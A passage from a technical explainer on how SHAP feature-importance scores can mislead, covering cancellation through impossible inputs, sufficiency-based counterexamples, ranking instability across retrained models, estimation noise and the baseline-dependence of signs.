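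These examples prove that a SHAP value of zero can mislead, but not how often this happens in models that weren't designed to produce it. Exact cancellation is presumably rare. In the parcel model, it requires impossible parcels with predictions five times as large as any real parcel's. But partial cancellation is enough to push a feature down a ranking, and an auditor also has to consider that a model may have been designed to mislead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that Slack and others used the same gap between real and impossible inputs in 2020 to disguise an unfair model as a fair one.

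### Looking beyond the data

The remedy is to compute SHAP values for the impossible cases too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the *extended distribution*, in which every feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of all the others. For the ring, this distribution covers the whole surrounding square. For the parcels, it makes all six rows of the table possible, with a northern parcel going by sea one time in nine. The mean absolute SHAP value then rises from 0 to 0.67 for destination and from 0.67 to 0.89 for transport.

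Their central theorem (Theorem 6) states that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point the extended distribution can produce if and only if the function doesn't depend on that feature anywhere among those points. One direction is easy, since a feature that never changes the output never makes a marginal contribution. For the other, they write the SHAP value as a difference:

$$\phi_i = A_i f - B_i f$$

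*A*<sub>i</sub>*f* is a weighted average of the value functions in which feature *i* is known. *B*<sub>i</sub>*f* is the same average of those in which feature *i* is unknown, so it doesn't vary with feature *i*. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so *A*<sub>i</sub>*f* doesn't vary with feature *i* either.

The last step is to show that *f* itself doesn't depend on feature *i*. The operation *A*<sub>i</sub> turns functions that don't depend on feature *i* into others that don't. If it is also invertible, no other function can turn into one of these, so *f* can't depend on the feature either. Invertibility is the hardest part to prove because the operations that make up *A*<sub>i</sub> give different results in different orders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a result from the theory of Lie algebras to write all these operations as upper triangular matrices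 at once. The operation for the case where every feature is known leaves *f* unchanged, which keeps zeros off the diagonal of the sum.

The argument holds only over the whole extended distribution. On the real data alone, *A*<sub>i</sub>*f* also includes the model's outputs at points outside that data, and in the parcel model those outputs cancelled the destination's contributions.

In practice a score is small instead of exactly zero, and a second theorem covers that case. Suppose the model has *n* features and an output between 0 and 1, and feature *i* has a mean absolute SHAP value of at most ε, with everything computed on the extended distribution. Then some function *g* that doesn't use feature *i* satisfies

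$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big] < n^2\varepsilon$$

This guarantee is loose. If the output is between 0 and 1, always predicting its mean gives a mean squared difference of 0.25 or less, so the bound adds nothing unless ε is below 0.25/*n*², which is 0.0025 for ten features and about 0.0003 for thirty. The bound also applies only to the average over the extended distribution. If the features are strongly correlated, realistic cases may be a small part of that distribution, and the error on them could be much larger than the average.

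The remedy itself is easy to apply:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table separately. This keeps every feature's distribution and destroys the links between features.
2. Run Kernel SHAP on the shuffled table, using it both as the background data and as the cases to explain.
3. Average the absolute values as usual.

A third theorem proves nearly the same bound for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for how far its estimates are from the values they converge to as the data grow. The bound holds even if those values are not close to the exact SHAP values, which is useful because Bhattacharjee and colleagues know of no result on how well Kernel SHAP approximates the exact values.

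The ordinary mean absolute SHAP value summarises predictions for real customers, while the shuffled version summarises predictions for artificial customers who combine one person's income with another's debts. It makes sense to use the shuffled version before dropping a feature, and the ordinary one to describe the population.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend either as a first choice for dropping features, since better methods exist. In a collection of recent scientific papers, they found that researchers often mention dropping features this way but are careful about doing it. Most use the ranking to choose features for closer study, so a feature with a wrongly low score goes unexamined.

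### Sufficient sets and relevant features

The parcel model went wrong because of impossible inputs, but Huang and Marques-Silva's examples go wrong without any. They make every combination of feature values equally likely, so the features are independent, and interventional and conditional SHAP agree. The extended distribution is then the same as the original, so shuffling the columns can't help.

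Their standard of comparison comes from logic. For a given prediction, a set of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at the case's own values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. For a classifier κ, a case *x* and a set *S*, this means

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S:\quad \kappa(x') = \kappa(x)$$

A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. Researchers call minimal sufficient sets "abductive explanations". A feature is *relevant* to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise. In "1 OR 1", either value guarantees the result by itself, so there are two minimal sufficient sets and both features are relevant.

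Changing the values of certain minimal sets of features can also change the prediction. Together, all such sets contain exactly the same features as the minimal sufficient sets, so an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) add in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that the smallest change that flips a prediction never involves an irrelevant feature.

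### Averaging class labels

Some of their best-known examples compute SHAP values from class labels treated as numbers. The following small example belongs to a family described in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). A classifier has two features, each 0 or 1. If *x*₁ = 1, the class is 1. If *x*₁ = 0, the class is 4 when *x*₂ = 0 and 0 when *x*₂ = 1. The case to explain is (1, 1), so the prediction is class 1. Fixing *x*₁ = 1 guarantees this prediction whatever the value of *x*₂, so *x*₁ is relevant and *x*₂ is irrelevant.

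The average label over the four possible inputs is 1.5. It is 1 if only *x*₁ is known, 0.5 if only *x*₂ is known, and 1 if both are. So *x*₁ lowers the average by 0.5 when it comes first and raises it by 0.5 when it comes second, and its SHAP value is zero even though it decides the class. *x*₂ lowers the average by 1 when it comes first and leaves it unchanged when it comes second, so its SHAP value is −0.5, which is the whole difference between the prediction and the average label.

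But the labels 4 and 0 are only names for two classes that this case doesn't belong to. Swapping them changes nothing about when the classifier predicts class 1, and it changes both scores:

| Output being explained | SHAP value of *x*₁ | SHAP value of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The label, as given | 0 | −0.5 |
| The label, with 4 and 0 swapped | −1 | +0.5 |
| 1 if the class is 1, otherwise 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

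Huang and Marques-Silva give the general formula. Let *a* be the label when *x*₁ = 1, *b* the label for the input (0, 1) and *c* the label for (0, 0). At the case (1, 1),

$$\phi_1 = \frac{a}{2} - \frac{3b}{8} - \frac{c}{8}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{b-c}{8}$$

The score of *x*₂ depends only on the gap between the two other labels, not on *a*, the class being explained, so anyone who can choose the labels can make the score as large as they like.

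If the labels are just codes, the problem is averaging them. An average of 1.5 across three loan products coded 0, 1 and 4 is meaningless, and so is a SHAP value computed from it. Computing SHAP values for whether the case is in the predicted class, as in the last row of the table, avoids this problem. So does computing them for the probability of one class. Létoffé and colleagues recognise the objection and grant that most classifiers in real use output a number such as a probability.

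In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) tested how much of the criticism depends on using labels as the output. They checked all 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees with more than two classes, taken from the earlier counterexamples. With labels as the output, the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs. This never happened when they replaced the label with an indicator of whether the class stays the same. For these trees, the misrankings seem to have come entirely from averaging labels.

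Sometimes the labels are real quantities. *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article from the same research group, describes a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The prediction for honours students is always 1. Among the others, arts students get 4 if they come from a non-urban household and 7 if they come from an urban one, and everyone else gets 0. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, the SHAP values are 0 for honours status, −0.5 for field of study and +0.08 for household. Changing the 4 and 7 to 2 and 3 gives honours status the largest magnitude, with a value of 0.28. The article calls the reason for this change "inscrutable".

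A feature can have a SHAP value of zero even when the prediction depends on it. Suppose a model predicts 1 for a science student with honours, 0 for science students without honours, and 1.5 on average across all students. Learning that the student has honours lowers the expected prediction from 1.5 to 1 if we know nothing else, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 if we already know that the student studies science. SHAP averages these two effects, so honours status gets a value of zero. Field of study gets −0.5, which correctly reflects that most of the average comes from arts students and this student isn't one. But it would be badly wrong to conclude from the zero that honours status doesn't matter here, because the model would predict 0 for this student without honours.

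### Two classes and continuous outputs

With only two classes, 0 and 1, there are no arbitrary labels to average, so the problem is milder, but it remains. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a function of four features that we can think of as an alarm. The alarm sounds if it is switched on and exactly one of its three sensors has tripped. Suppose it is on but silent because no sensor has tripped.

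The only minimal sufficient set consists of the three sensors, because an alarm with no tripped sensors is silent whether it's on or off. The switch is therefore irrelevant to this prediction, yet it has the largest SHAP value in magnitude, +0.17, compared with −0.12 for each sensor. An alarm that is off never sounds, so learning that it is on doubles the expected output unless all three sensors are already known to be quiet. Explaining silence instead of sound would reverse the signs but not change the magnitudes. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions like this exist for any number of features, starting at four.

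A relevant feature can also have a SHAP value of zero. Suppose the output equals *x*₁ when *x*₃ = 0 and *x*₂ when *x*₃ = 1. When all three features are 1, knowing both *x*₂ and *x*₃ guarantees an output of 1, but knowing only one of them doesn't, so *x*₃ is relevant. However, *x*₃ only selects between two features that have the same value, and its positive and negative contributions cancel.

*Explainability is Not a Game* measures how common such cases are by checking every yes-or-no function of four features except the two constant ones. In more than 99% of these functions, some irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score. In more than 55%, an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranks first. No function has a score of zero for every relevant feature and a non-zero score for every irrelevant one. These are shares of functions, not of predictions,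 and most of the functions look nothing like a trained model.

Published models are better evidence. Huang and Marques-Silva took two two-class decision trees from the literature and computed exact SHAP values for every possible input. One tree diagnoses a disease from symptoms, and the other predicts whether a fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs to the first tree (20%) and 82 of 486 inputs to the second (17%). In decision diagrams built from five public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the cases tested. These rates give every combination of feature values equal weight, although some combinations of symptoms are more common than others in real patients.

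For a patient over five years old from a rural area, with no vomiting and no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), the disease tree predicts the disease. This prediction has two minimal sufficient sets of features, age with area and age with the absence of vomiting. The SHAP values are 0.36 for age and 0.04 each for area and vomiting. The absence of petechiae is in neither set, so it is irrelevant to the prediction, but its SHAP value is −0.14, the second largest in magnitude.

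As with the alarm's switch, the irrelevant feature has a SHAP value that counts against the prediction. The tree predicts the disease despite the missing petechiae. Sorting by absolute value hides the sign. Looking at the sign would help in both cases but not in general, because in more than half of the four-feature functions, some irrelevant feature's SHAP value has the same sign as a relevant one's.

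The problem also affects regression models, whose outputs are genuine quantities. In one example from Létoffé and colleagues, two features are spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5. The output is *x*₁ if *x*₁ is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it is *x*₂ + 1 if *x*₂ is at least 0.5, and *x*₂ − 2 if *x*₂ is lower. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and fixing *x*₁ at 1 guarantees that output whatever *x*₂ is. The average output is 0.5 when neither feature is known, 1 when only *x*₁ is known, and 1.5 when only *x*₂ is known. Adding *x*₁ first therefore raises the average by 0.5, and adding it second lowers it by 0.5, so its SHAP value is zero, while that of *x*₂ is 0.5.

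This function has jumps, but the paper also constructs one without them, whose output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs (the "Lipschitz" condition of the title). The SHAP score of *x*₁ is again zero, and the score of *x*₂ can be made arbitrarily large. Smooth functions can show the same mismatch, so it seems safe to conclude that no ordinary regularity condition on the model, such as continuity or smoothness, will remove it.

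For continuous outputs, however, whether a feature is relevant depends on how close two outputs must be to count as the same. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* gives the example of a regression tree that outputs 1 whenever *x*₁ = 1, and 1.5 or −0.5 otherwise. At (1, 1), *x*₁ gets a SHAP score of zero and *x*₂ gets 0.25. The paper mistakenly sets the tolerance at 0.5, which makes 1.5 count as the same as 1. Fixing *x*₂ is then enough to keep the output within the tolerance, so the supposedly irrelevant *x*₂ becomes relevant. Any smaller tolerance makes *x*₂ irrelevant again, as the example requires.

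### Sufficiency and contribution

A defender of SHAP could reply that sufficiency and contribution need not rank features the same way. A sufficient set contains features whose values, if held fixed, would be enough to keep the prediction the same, while a SHAP value is one feature's share of the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this objection and answer that irrelevant features should have no importance and relevant ones should have some. They cite the smallest changes that flip the prediction as independent support. That support isn't very independent, because those changes are themselves minimal sets of features that can alter the prediction, and a theorem links such sets to the sufficient ones. They have a better argument based on what SHAP's supporters promised. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the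 prediction gets a contribution of 0, and a reader could easily take "no influence on the prediction" to cover the alarm's switch.

The dummy axiom behind that promise is narrower and doesn't cover the switch, because the switch changes the value of nearly every subset. The counterexamples break no axiom and their SHAP values are correct, so it is too strong to say that they refute Shapley values. They do refute the common interpretation that the features with the largest magnitudes are the ones this prediction depended on.

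The critics themselves have since come to blame the value function rather than the use of Shapley values as such. Létoffé and colleagues take this view, as do Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), who set out in *The Explanation Game* to keep Shapley values but use a different value function.

Sufficiency also has limitations. It doesn't show that the absence of petechiae counted against the diagnosis, which a doctor might want to know. It is all or nothing, so a set of features that guarantees the class for 99.9% of inputs is as insufficient as the empty set. In its standard form, it covers every possible input, including those that never occur. In the earlier example, destination alone is insufficient for a northern parcel only because the model predicts something else for northern parcels sent by sea, a combination that doesn't occur.

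### Scores built from sufficiency

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps the Shapley formula and tries out new value functions. Létoffé and colleagues want the scores to stay the same when someone renames the classes, to work for classes that aren't numbers, and to be zero for exactly the irrelevant features. Two of their proposals matter most here:

- **Same output:** *v*(*S*) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in *S* are fixed and the rest vary.
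- **Sufficiency:** *v*(*S*) is 1 if *S* is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't.

The same-output version, the indicator that removed all 43 misrankings, meets the first two requirements. It fails the third because it turns every classifier into a two-class one, and two-class classifiers also have counterexamples, such as the silent alarm.

The sufficiency version meets all three. It credits a feature whenever adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. The Shapley-Shubik index, a 1954 measure of voting power, likewise credits a voter for turning a losing coalition into a winning one. In the example with three class labels, *x*₁ gets 1 and *x*₂ gets 0. Each of the alarm's sensors gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. For the patient, age gets 2/3, while area and the absence of vomiting get 1/6 each. These are the same values as in Shapley's glove market because the structure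 is the same. Age corresponds to the left glove, and either of the other two features can complete the pair.

These scores are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction. They can also be harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits on which ordinary SHAP values take a manageable amount of time to compute, so no fast general method is likely to exist.

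Marques-Silva and colleagues address this with nuSHAP, a tool that checks sufficiency against a sample of cases instead of all possible inputs. A set of features counts as sufficient if every case in the sample that matches on those features has the same prediction. The tool adds features in random orders and records which one completes a sufficient set. This is fast, but the result depends on the sample. If nobody else in the sample has an applicant's exact income, income alone counts as sufficient because there are no other matching cases to check. The user therefore has to decide which values are close enough to match.

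Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using the same samples for both and giving most weight to the top three features. They report essentially no correlation between the two. This is good evidence that the tools measure different things on ordinary models as well as on constructed ones. The researchers take it as conclusive evidence that SHAP is flawed, but the comparison can't show which ranking is wrong, because its only standard of correctness is nuSHAP's own.

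## How stable the rankings are when features are correlated or the model is retrained

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed model, but organisations retrain their models, and a new model can rank the same features in a different order even when it is just as accurate as the old one.

Suppose a model predicts the severity of a tumour from two measurements of its size. Both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.98, and the true severity is their sum plus some noise. Training could easily produce either of these models:

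| Model | Mean absolute SHAP value of *x*₁ | Mean absolute SHAP value of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Each model differs from the true sum by half the difference between the two measurements. Because the measurements are nearly equal, the mean squared error is only 0.01, while the variance of the sum is 3.96. An error that small is easy to miss in a training set of ordinary size. If the measurements were uncorrelated, the same coefficients would produce a mean squared error equal to a quarter of the sum's variance, and training would correct them.

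The table shows interventional SHAP values. Conditional SHAP gives the two features 0.83 and 0.79 in the first model, a much smaller gap, but their order still reverses in the second model.

When many different models are about equally good, statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about what a ranking can achieve. They define three properties:

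- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it the larger importance.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties.

Suppose feature A is more important than feature B in one model and less important in another. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say A above B. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model in which B is more important. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful in this case.

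The proof requires only two models whose feature rankings differ, and assumes nothing about SHAP, correlation or accuracy. It can be this general because "stable" here means that the ranking is the same for every model. In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues themselves describe this version as trivially impossible.

(They also misreport an earlier impossibility result, by Bilodeau and colleagues in 2024, as a proof that efficiency and linearity can't coexist. SHAP has both properties. The 2024 result is that methods with both can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, if the class of possible models is rich enough.)

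Working out how often good models disagree about the order of two features takes more assumptions. If swapping the features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and the training procedure is random and treats all columns alike, each feature is equally likely to rank higher. Barring exact ties, any fixed order of the two is therefore wrong for half of all trained models.

Most correlated features are not exactly interchangeable. Let Δ be the average difference between their importances over many trained models, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. If the differences are roughly normal, the share of models with the less common order, called the flip rate, is

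$$\text{flip rate} \approx \Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate is 50% when Δ is zero, 16% when Δ equals σ and about 2% when it is twice σ.

Correlation makes a ranking unstable only when the features are also similar in importance. In 50 boosted-tree models of a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importances, had a flip rate of 2%. In Lending Club loan data, Caraker and colleagues found three groups of correlated features but no unstable pairs.

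### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues took 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. On each one they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value on the same cases. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning its order flipped in at least 3 of the 20 models.

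By this test, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable. These included 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

The 68% figure counts datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, even if that pair is at the bottom of the ranking, where nobody would act on it. The survey didn't test how often the "most important feature" changes, although the paper's introduction describes the result that way.

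Caraker and colleagues also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a pair with a true flip rate of exactly 10% would flip in at least 3 of 20 models only 32% of the time. But the test can also overstate instability. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% would meet the same threshold 7.5% of the time, and a dataset with twenty independent pairs like that would count as unstable about 79% of the time. This may partly explain why nearly all the datasets with many features failed. The survey is good evidence that some instability is normal in correlated data, but we can't learn much from it about how often that instability affects the features people care about.

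Studies that compare whole rankings give mixed results. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), the average rank correlation between training runs on elite football data was 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), the average was 0.917 for a linear model but only 0.76 to 0.79 for ensembles of trees. According to the freight study, the low figures are due to the many features with importance near zero, whose order is mostly noise, and the leading features are more reliable.

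Switching to another type of model changed the top of the ranking more. In the freight study, the overlap between the top five features, averaged across pairs of model types, was 0.44, or about three features in common.

### Boosting, the Lasso and random forests

Boosted trees are trained in sequence, each fitting the errors left by the earlier ones. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads propose that this gives a lasting advantage to whichever correlated feature the first tree happens to use, because later trees are more likely to use it too, which concentrates importance on that feature.

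*The Attribution Impossibility* puts a number on the advantage. It assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to how many times the trees split on it. It also assumes that, out of *T* trees and with a correlation of ρ, the first feature gets *T*/(2 − ρ²) splits and each other feature in its group gets (1 − ρ²)*T*/(2 − ρ²). The ratio of their importances is then

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

which is about 10 at a correlation of 0.95. The proofs are computer-checked, so the ratio does follow from these assumptions, but real trees don't fit them well. At that correlation, the measured ratio of splits was 2.2 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 2.0 for trees of depth 6. Importance per split also varied a lot between features. Caraker and colleagues credit the proportionality assumption to Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, which contains no model of tree splits.

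The proposed mechanism also has a gap, because fitting a tree to feature A removes more of A's signal from the errors than of B's, which ought to favour B in the next tree. The experiments are more persuasive. In a group of five equally important features, importance became more concentrated as a single model grew. One model with about 15,000 trees had the least repeatable rankings of all the methods tested, with an average rank correlation of 0.938 between runs, against 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model. However, the large model also predicted worse and was less stable even with uncorrelated features, so overfitting may be partly responsible.

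The Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. In small samples it often drops one of two near-duplicate features. Which one it drops depends on the data, since the Lasso solution involves no random seed. Caraker and colleagues overstate this when they say that the Lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the others, which would make the ratio infinite at any positive correlation. If the outcome is *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.5, the Lasso gives both the same coefficient in a large sample, and a strong enough penalty removes both at once.

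A random forest trains its trees independently, so interchangeable features get about the same number of splits, and the ratio of their importances approaches 1 as the forest grows. Their order doesn't become more stable, because each feature is still equally likely to rank first. However, readers can see from the plot that the two bars are almost the same length. Caraker and colleagues did not test their claims about the Lasso and forests on data. *Local MDI+* (2025) reports that forests trained with different seeds also give different feature rankings for single predictions.

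### Averaging over many models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues recommend is to average the importances over many models:

1. Train the same kind of model many times, for example 25 times, with different seeds.
2. Compute each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every model.
3. Average these values over the models.
4. For each pair of correlated features, divide the average difference in importance by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, report the pair as tied.

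The first-mover paper describes a more elaborate version called DASH, which trains 200 models with varied settings and keeps a small, diverse selection. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, DASH and plain retraining with 30 seeds both had an average rank correlation of 0.977 between repeated runs. On the breast cancer data, DASH reached 0.925 and plain retraining about 0.86, both far higher than the 0.376 of a single tuned model.

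Averaging works by reducing noise, so it can only settle an order that exists. To bring the flip rate of a pair down to 5%, the number of models *M* has to be at least

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For the two measures of tumour size with a 48% flip rate, this comes to about 120 models. Averaging over 10 models only lowered the flip rate to 45%, and averaging over 25 lowered it to 30%. Caraker and colleagues report 0% for averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so presumably every average of 50 was the same. In their summary, they claim a flip rate below 1% with 25 models, which contradicts the 30% they report here.

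If two features are exactly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them. Their averages get closer together as models are added, but which one is higher remains a matter of chance. Step 4 is therefore essential, and a stable ranking leaves some pairs undecided. Laberge and colleagues had already made a similar suggestion in 2023, to report only the orderings that all good models agree on.

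Interchangeable features should tie. But step 4 counts any two features as tied when its test finds no difference between them, and with few models the test will miss real differences. "Unresolved" would be a more accurate label for those pairs.

### Is the instability an error?

Whether a change in the ranking is an error depends on what the ranking is meant to describe. The two tumour models use their inputs differently. A measurement error that raises *x*₁ by 1 would raise the first model's prediction by 1.5 and the second's by 0.5. Each interventional ranking is correct for its own model, and an averaged ranking that showed a tie would be wrong for both.

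Caraker and colleagues accept that when a model uses feature A and not feature B, an attribution that credits only A is legitimate. In their synthetic tests, they define the correct answer as equal credit for all features in a correlated group, and they acknowledge that this favours their own method.

When a model is retrained with a different seed, its actual reliance on a proxy for a protected attribute can change. *The Attribution Impossibility* doesn't account for this when it argues that auditing a model for such reliance is a coin flip, on the grounds that the result depends on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance. An auditor who examines the deployed model can get the right answer for that model, but has to repeat the audit after retraining. The same applies to a lender whose main reason for refusing an applicant changes when it retrains its model.

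The instability is a serious problem when someone uses one model's ranking to draw conclusions about the world. A researcher who reports from a single model that tumour perimeter matters more than tumour area is reporting an accident of training. The averaged ranking is better because it describes what this kind of model tends to learn from the data, though it still doesn't establish which feature is a cause.

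### Noise in the SHAP values themselves

Rankings can also change without retraining. Methods such as Kernel SHAP estimate SHAP values from a random sample of background cases and feature subsets, and a new sample gives new estimates. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated this noise from the effect of retraining by changing the training seed with the explanation settings fixed, then drawing new background samples with the model fixed.

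One study examined rankings for single predictions, using 100 background cases per run. On a credit dataset with 45,000 rows, two runs on the same neural network and the same applicant ranked a different feature first 43% of the time. The SHAP values hardly changed between runs, but several features had similar magnitudes, so small errors were enough to reorder them.

Retraining generally mattered more than estimation noise on the two small datasets (392 and 988 rows), and less on the two large ones. This fits a result from Caraker and colleagues on 569 breast cancer cases, where retraining a neural network made 87% of feature pairs unstable. Drawing new background samples for a fixed network made only 11% unstable, or 4% with a larger background.

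Using a fixed summary of the background data makes the results more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. Hwang and colleagues replaced the background cases with cluster centres, a common shortcut. Repeated runs agreed much better, but their top three features often differed from those computed with the full background.

Estimation noise goes away with enough computation, unlike the effect of retraining, and an analyst can test whether it has. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, compare the top feature with every feature below it. The test accounts for the top feature having been chosen because its estimate was the highest. If the top feature passes, they test the second against those below it, and so on until one fails. The probability that any of the verified ranks is wrong is at most a level set in advance, such as 5%. A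 variant tests whether the top *K* features are the right set, in any order.

In trials on five datasets, the test's error rates stayed within the chosen level. But on German credit data, at the 5% level, the test couldn't verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases. More sampling helps, but the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between two features' SHAP values, so halving the gap quadruples the number.

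Goldwasser and Hooker allow ranking by absolute value, and their framework includes the mean absolute SHAP value. However, their test assumes unbiased estimates, and the mean absolute value of noisy SHAP estimates is biased. If a feature's true SHAP value is zero in every case and the estimates have normal errors with standard deviation 0.1, its estimated mean absolute value will be about 0.08, however many cases the analyst averages. Exact SHAP values, which are available for tree models, avoid this bias. Even with exact values, the test verifies a ranking for only one model, so with enough cases both tumour models would pass it, although they rank different features first.

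## What the sign is measured against: baseline, output scale and class

Ranking features by magnitude discards the sign, but people who look at a single prediction usually read the sign, and most take it as a push towards a class. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, give the standard interpretation for models that predict the log-odds of success, in which positive SHAP values contribute towards a prediction of success and negative ones towards a prediction of failure. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Network and Explainable AI for Reducing Tissue-of-Origin Signal* (2025), a study of cancer mortality, likewise treats positive values as contributions towards "deceased" and negative ones towards "alive".

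*Explainability is Not a Game* cites Štrumbelj and Kononenko for a different reading, in which any nonzero SHAP value, positive or negative, means that the feature can contribute to changing the prediction, and zero means that it contributes nothing. The article's own example of the honours student contradicts this reading, because honours status had a SHAP value of zero even though the prediction depended on it.

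In *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023) derived an exact formula for SHAP values in naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class. In that formula, a feature's SHAP value is the information the feature's value gives about the class, minus the average of that information over the dataset.

Of these readings, only deviation from an average follows from the definition. Whether a positive deviation means a push towards a class depends on the baseline, the output and the class, and changing any of them can reverse the sign.

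### The baseline and the decision threshold

Suppose a bank approves a loan whenever its model gives the applicant an approval probability of at least 0.50. The baseline is the model's average output over past applicants, 0.80, and a new applicant gets 0.60. This applicant's SHAP values sum to −0.20, but the bank still approves the loan. If the baseline were 0.30, the same applicant's SHAP values would sum to +0.30.

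The signs of single features can reverse in the same way. Let the approval probability be 0.02 times income minus 0.01 times debt, both in thousands of euros. The new applicant earns 40,000 and owes 20,000, which gives 0.60. In a linear model, each interventional SHAP value is the coefficient times the distance from the background average:

| Average income in background | Average debt in background | Baseline | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt |
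|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 16,000 | 0.80 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |

Both features count against the applicant when the background is a prosperous group and in the applicant's favour when it is a poorer one, even though the applicant, the model and the decision are the same in both rows.

Lin and Fukuyama explain a prediction for one person from the Adult dataset. Their model predicts log-odds of −6.75, and therefore an income below $50,000. Having no capital gains makes the largest negative contribution. But only about a quarter of people in the dataset earn more than $50,000, so the average log-odds are almost certainly negative. The model would have predicted "below $50,000" even if every SHAP value had been zero.

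A feature can have negative SHAP values even if the bank approves every applicant. Its signed values average to zero over the background data, so if they are positive for some applicants, they must be negative for others.

One might try to fix the problem by measuring from the threshold. If every background case has an output of exactly 0.50, the SHAP values of anyone above the threshold have a positive sum and those of anyone below it have a negative one. However, very different people can score 0.50. Someone who earns 30,000 and owes 10,000 does, and so does someone who earns 45,000 and owes 40,000. Compared with the lower earner, our applicant gets +0.20 for income and −0.10 for debt. Compared with the higher earner, it is −0.10 for income and +0.20 for debt. Putting the baseline at the threshold settles the sign of the total but not the sign of any feature. (Lenders face this choice when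 they explain refusals: in a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the leading factor for one applicant changed with the comparison group.)

The baseline matters even more when someone averages signed SHAP values over many cases. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explained a linear classifier using 100 training cases as the background, averaged each feature's signed values over 2,000 held-out cases, and based its comparisons of direction on those averages. In a linear model, such an average is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's means in the two samples. If both samples come from the same population, the average's sign depends largely on which sample happened to have the higher mean. The study also reports the share of cases in which a feature's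 SHAP value has its more common sign, which is more useful because a share near 50% shows that neither sign is typical.

Even evidence in favour of a class can get a negative SHAP value. Credit analysts often use the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Lemaire and colleagues show that, for naive Bayes, the SHAP value in log-odds is the weight of evidence minus its population average. Suppose 90% of borrowers repay, and the model knows their type of employment:

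| Employment | Share of repayers | Share of defaulters | Weight of evidence for repaying | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 60% | 20% | +1.10 | +0.67 |
| Self-employed | 33% | 30% | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Temporary | 7% | 50% | −1.97 | −2.39 |

Self-employment is slightly more common among people who repay, so it is weak evidence of repayment. It gets a negative SHAP value because the average borrower's employment status is stronger evidence of repayment.

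### Log-odds, probability or decision

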